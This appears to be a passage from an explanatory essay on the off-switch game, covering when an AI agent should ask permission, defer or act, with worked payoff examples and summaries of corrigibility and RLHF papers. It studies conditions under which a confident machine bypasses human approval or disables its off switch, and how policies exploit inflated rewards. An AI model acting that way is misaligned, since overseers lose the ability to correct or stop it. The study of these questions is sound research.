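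Suppose the person in the worked example decides wrongly with probability q, whether the action is good or bad. Asking is then worth

0.6(1 − q) − 0.8q − 0.1 = 0.5 − 1.4q

Asking is better than doing nothing if q is below about 36%. If the action is good with probability 0.9 instead, the agent has less to learn and should ask only if q is below about 9%. Above that, it does better to act without permission. A confident machine therefore has a reason to bypass people whose judgement a less confident machine would accept.

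The two kinds of error also do different amounts of harm. Someone who approves every action never blocks a good one, but she also lets every bad one through. Asking her is worth 0.6 − 0.8 − 0.1 = −0.3, which is worse than acting at once. A confirmation button that people click without reading the request has the same effect.

#### If the machine's beliefs are wrong

All these calculations use the robot's own beliefs. If it assigns an action a 0.99 probability of being good when the true probability is 0.6, it acts at once. It expects to gain 0.97 points but loses 0.2 on average.

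*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) objects to relying on the robot's uncertainty for this reason. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general framework behind the off-switch game, a robot tries to maximise a human's reward without knowing what it is. The paper argues that a shutdown button is a last resort for a malfunctioning system, so it should work even if the designers made a critical error in specifying the robot's prior beliefs or reward function. It suggests a small, verified module that can override the robot's actions. The robot should have no incentive to remove or ignore the module and a small incentive to keep it, even if much of the rest of the design is wrong. The paper considers it feasible to describe such systems within CIRL.

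*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) finds that a robot obeys less than it should when its model leaves out features that matter to the human, and obeys more when its model includes irrelevant extra features. For example, a program that ranks flats only by size and location can't represent the fact that the buyer's sister lives next door to one of them. If the buyer chooses that flat, the program may treat her choice as a mistake. The paper therefore recommends giving the robot a more complex model, so that it errs on the side of obedience, although a robot with a perfect model would do better by deciding for itself when to obey.

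*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two more reasons why an AI agent might not defer even if it is uncertain. It might not value learning, in which case the theorem about free information gives it no reason to wait. Or it might value learning but not be certain that it would learn people's actual preferences. A tired user who approves an action may regret it the next morning, so her approval is only partial evidence of what she wants.

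#### If the human is missing information

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, a woman wants an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether its code is written for the old version or the new one. The four combinations are equally likely, and these are the payoffs from running the code:

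| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks for permission but cannot say which code it has. The person it asks should refuse on version 1.0, where the code would do harm on average, and agree on version 2.0. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The assistant can do better by asking only about new code and running old code without asking. The average payoff is then (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. This works partly because she can infer from being asked that the code is new, so she can refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0 without guessing.

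If the assistant could also tell her which code it had, she would allow only the two combinations with positive payoffs, and the average payoff would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can communicate everything it has observed, the other side can safely make all the decisions. But giving the human more information, giving the assistant less information, or letting them exchange only a limited message can have the unexpected effect of making the assistant ask less often.

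Their model assumes that asking carries no penalty, that the human is rational and that the game is played only once. Even so, it gives a practical reason to be careful about how an agent asks. "Shall I go ahead?" is a poor question if the user cannot see what the agent has found out.

### Uncertainty learned from comparisons

In the original game, the robot starts with a probability distribution over U. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study a robot that has to learn its distribution from comparisons, as a reward model does. In their example, a woman compares risottos with different amounts of butter. The robot uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can represent many plausible utility curves at once. With 8 comparisons the curves still differ a lot, and with 30 they are much closer together. The robot then decides whether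 to use a new recipe, keep the old one or ask.

The researchers simulated 1,000 such decisions, each based on 30 comparisons with some random errors. They tested three methods that kept a distribution over utility curves and one that kept only the most probable curve. The robot never asked when it used the single curve, but it sometimes did with the other three methods, which led to decisions fairly similar to each other.

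Benavoli and colleagues liken the single curve to a neural network that gives no measure of uncertainty, and conclude that developers should not build AI systems on such models. This is a good argument for keeping the uncertainty, but the simulation does not show that a system without it can never ask. For example, developers could train a chatbot to ask questions by giving it examples. The researchers also count every decision not to ask as disabling the off switch, although a machine that acts without asking may still let someone stop it.

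They also prove that if asking reduces the robot's reward by any amount, a robot with no uncertainty never asks, even if the human is perfectly rational. They therefore advise people who value the off switch not to penalise the robot for sending messages. Automated judges that give chatbots lower scores for asking clarifying questions go against this advice.

Asking may also fail because the person cannot compare the options. Benavoli and colleagues model this by assuming that the person accepts both options if their utilities are closer than some limit. If the robot knows she will accept both, it should not ask. If it is uncertain, it can follow a cautious rule and ask only if the worse of the two possible results is at least as good as deciding alone, or a more permissive rule and ask if the better result is. If a listener cannot decide between two recordings, asking again which she prefers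 would be useless, but asking whether she wants energy or poetry tonight might help.

### Asking when people disagree

The robot in the off-switch game is uncertain about one person's preferences. A reward model represents many people's preferences, and the group's preferences can be known with certainty while the next user's remain uncertain. For example, a developer may know that exactly 55% of users want short answers. Asking the next user would then help determine what that user wants, but collecting more data about the population would not.

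If a satisfied user counts as 1 and a dissatisfied user as 0, asking raises the average from 0.55 to 1, so asking is worthwhile if its burden is less than 0.45 on the same scale. A question about length may still be too much of a burden if the user has to answer it every time. If everyone must get the same result, as in a clinic that can afford only one treatment, asking the next patient adds only one more vote.

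The causes of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues identified suggest when asking the user a question would help. One user told a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response, the chatbot introduced itself as a server, and in the other, it displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both were reasonable interpretations, and a short question would have shown which one the user meant. But if annotators disagree because some missed a factual error, the chatbot should check the fact instead of asking the user what she prefers.

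A chatbot also has to recognise when people would disagree. The best AUROC on MultiPref is 0.615. If the scores for divided and undivided pairs follow normal distributions with the same spread, a threshold that catches half of the divided pairs would also flag about a third of the undivided ones. A chatbot that asked a question whenever a pair was flagged would annoy many users for no reason, which might be acceptable for medical advice but not for recipes.

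### Caution without asking

When an agent has nobody to ask, or no time to ask, it can choose the action whose worst possible result is least bad. In the worked example, an agent following this rule does nothing, which is right when the action is good with probability 0.6. But it also does nothing at 0.99, where acting is worth 0.97 on average, because the harm is still possible. Ignoring the probabilities discards the degrees as completely as a majority vote does.

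A less extreme approach is to subtract a penalty for disagreement or uncertainty, as Siththaranjan and colleagues did to discourage harmful answers. In matters of taste, though, this penalty can favor bland options, and using it everywhere would produce an inoffensive chatbot that few people love. Suppose 55% of readers value a poem at 1 and the other 45% value it at 0, while everyone values a blander poem at 0.5. The first poem has the higher average, 0.55, but its standard deviation is about 0.5. Subtracting 0.2 times the standard deviation lowers its score to 0.45, below the blander poem's 0.5.

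Another form of caution deals with rewards that are wrong. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, study training in which developers repeatedly retrain the reward model on people's judgements of the policy's latest responses. This should correct the reward model's errors, but it can reinforce them because the policy moves towards responses with inflated rewards, which then make up much of the data for the next round. The researchers call this "alignment collapse", a different problem from the loss of degrees of preference.

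The problem arises partly because ordinary training treats the current reward model as fixed. Suppose a response has a reward of 5, but people would value it at only 2. If the policy produces it often, people's feedback should eventually lower the reward. A policy that took this into account would have less reason to produce the response. Gauthier and colleagues show that such a policy would maximise the current reward plus a term that measures how producing a response changes the reward model's future scores. Their method adds an approximation of this term to ordinary training. It prevented the problem in small simulations and in tests with Llama-3.2-1B, a very small language model.

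This method would not help the 45% of users who want long answers. If the reward model gives short answers a slightly higher reward because slightly more people prefer them, there is no error to correct.

### Reversibility, repetition and the meaning of the degree

Small changes to the worked example can change the best choice:

| Situation | Act at once | Do nothing | Ask first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
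| Original example | −0.20 | 0 | 0.50 | Ask |
| The harm is 200 points instead of 2 | −79.40 | 0 | 0.50 | Ask |
| Someone can undo most of the harm, leaving a loss of 0.2 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.50 | Act |
| Asking costs 0.7 instead of 0.1 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.10 | Do nothing |
| The person answers wrongly 40% of the time | −0.20 | 0 | −0.06 | Do nothing |
| One answer settles 100 uses | −0.20 | 0 | 0.599 | Ask |

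If a mistake is easy to undo, the agent can act first and let the user object. Most people would want a chatbot to handle a poem or a paragraph this way. Surgery is hard to undo, and so is deleting files without a backup. Undoing a mistake also requires someone to notice it, so an error that looks like a good answer is not really reversible.

Repetition can make asking less burdensome, but it matters what the 0.6 measures. Suppose it is the probability that a new medical treatment works, and the treatment either helps every patient or harms every patient. One inexpensive trial can then settle the question for a million patients. A policy of treating everyone without the trial has a 60% chance of gaining a million points and a 40% chance of losing two million. Treating more patients does not average out the risk, because every patient's outcome depends on the same fact.

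If 0.6 is instead the share of patients whom the treatment helps, treating everyone will almost certainly lose about 200,000 points. No single question can prevent this. The clinic has to find out about each patient separately, which deducts 100,000 points in total, but the result is a gain of about 500,000.

If 0.6 is how often one person says yes, asking once may not be enough, as with the patient deciding on surgery. If 0.6 means that everyone finds the action slightly better than doing nothing, the agent can act without asking, because there is no hidden harm to uncover.
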